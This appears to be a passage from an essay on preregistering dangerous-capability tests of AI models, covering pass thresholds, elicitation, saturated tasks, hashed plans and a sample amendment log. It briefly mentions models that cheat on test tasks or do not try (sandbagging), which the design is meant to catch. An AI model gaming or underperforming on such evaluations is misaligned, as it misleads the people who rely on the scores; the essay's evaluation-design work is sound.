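The threshold is based on a tolerable margin. The company decides that it could accept a success rate below 20%, and it has to defend that number. A model with a true rate of 20% would pass, by solving 13 or fewer of the 100 tasks, just under 5% of the time. A model with a true rate of 10% would pass about 88% of the time. The calculation assumes that the 100 tasks are a fair sample of such break-ins.

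The rule on cheating reverses METR's usual practice of counting cheating runs as failures, which would let a model that cheated constantly pass a test for danger. The easy tasks also guard against wrongly passing a model. If the new model fails tasks that an older one solves, the harness is probably broken or the model isn't trying, and a low score wouldn't show that it lacks dangerous capabilities.

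Elicitation has to adapt to the model, because nobody can write the best prompts for a model they haven't used. The plan therefore fixes the time and the tuning tasks but leaves the prompts open until tuning ends. The company could still set the time budget too low, so tuning continues while scores are rising. No plan of this kind can rule out a determined attacker spending a year on elicitation.

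**Tasks saturate.** Vaccaro's template allows rules for this, such as switching to harder items if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%. A test for danger needs a limit on such a rule. If the model solves nearly all the tuning tasks, the company can use the reserve tasks to measure the extent of the model's ability, but a poor score on them can't replace a failed primary outcome. Otherwise the company could switch outcomes by making the test harder until the model failed it.

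**There is little time for testing before a launch.** This plan would take about a month. The AI Security Institute allows one to two weeks for its quickest automated tests, including checks and reporting, and several weeks for its deepest ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) also says developers need to consider realistic testing timelines. Most of the page doesn't depend on the model, so the company can reuse it for each launch, changing the version name and replacing any tasks that have leaked. The page should also state that an unfinished test can't support a reassuring conclusion.

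The worst thing about a new model may be something nobody thought to test, so a company has good reason to include a week of open-ended probing, though it still needs a plan. It can treat unplanned findings of danger differently from unplanned findings of safety, as the European regulator does with unexpected deaths in a trial. An unplanned discovery that the model is dangerous should be enough to trigger safeguards, but an unplanned sign that it is harmless should not override a failed threshold.

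A company may not want to publish a plan that would help hackers. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) describes a way of proving that a plan hasn't changed. Before making any measurements, the team computed a hash of its criteria file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and archived both. It also wrote down beforehand the claim it would make for each possible outcome, and archived any amendment before collecting the data it covered. The team reported that its first-stage experiments failed all three preregistered criteria. A company could publish the hash and show the plan itself only to a regulator. It should use a newer hashing method than MD5, which the team used, because people can now construct two different files with the same MD5 hash.

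The log for the invented test might look like this.

| Date | Change | Scores already seen | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March | Five more days of tuning | Tuning tasks | Nothing more, because the plan provides for it |
| 26 March | Replaces a tool that keeps crashing | 30 scoring tasks | Repeats all 100 tasks and reports both sets |
| 2 April | Finds that one grader accepted a wrong answer | All 100 tasks | Checks every grader before correcting any |

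The last entry matters most, because the correction would lower the model's count from 14 solved tasks to 13, which is a pass. The grader may well be wrong, but the testers found the fault by looking only at tasks the model had solved, which is as one-sided as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench failures. Someone who doesn't know which tasks the model solved should check all 100 graders before the company recounts.
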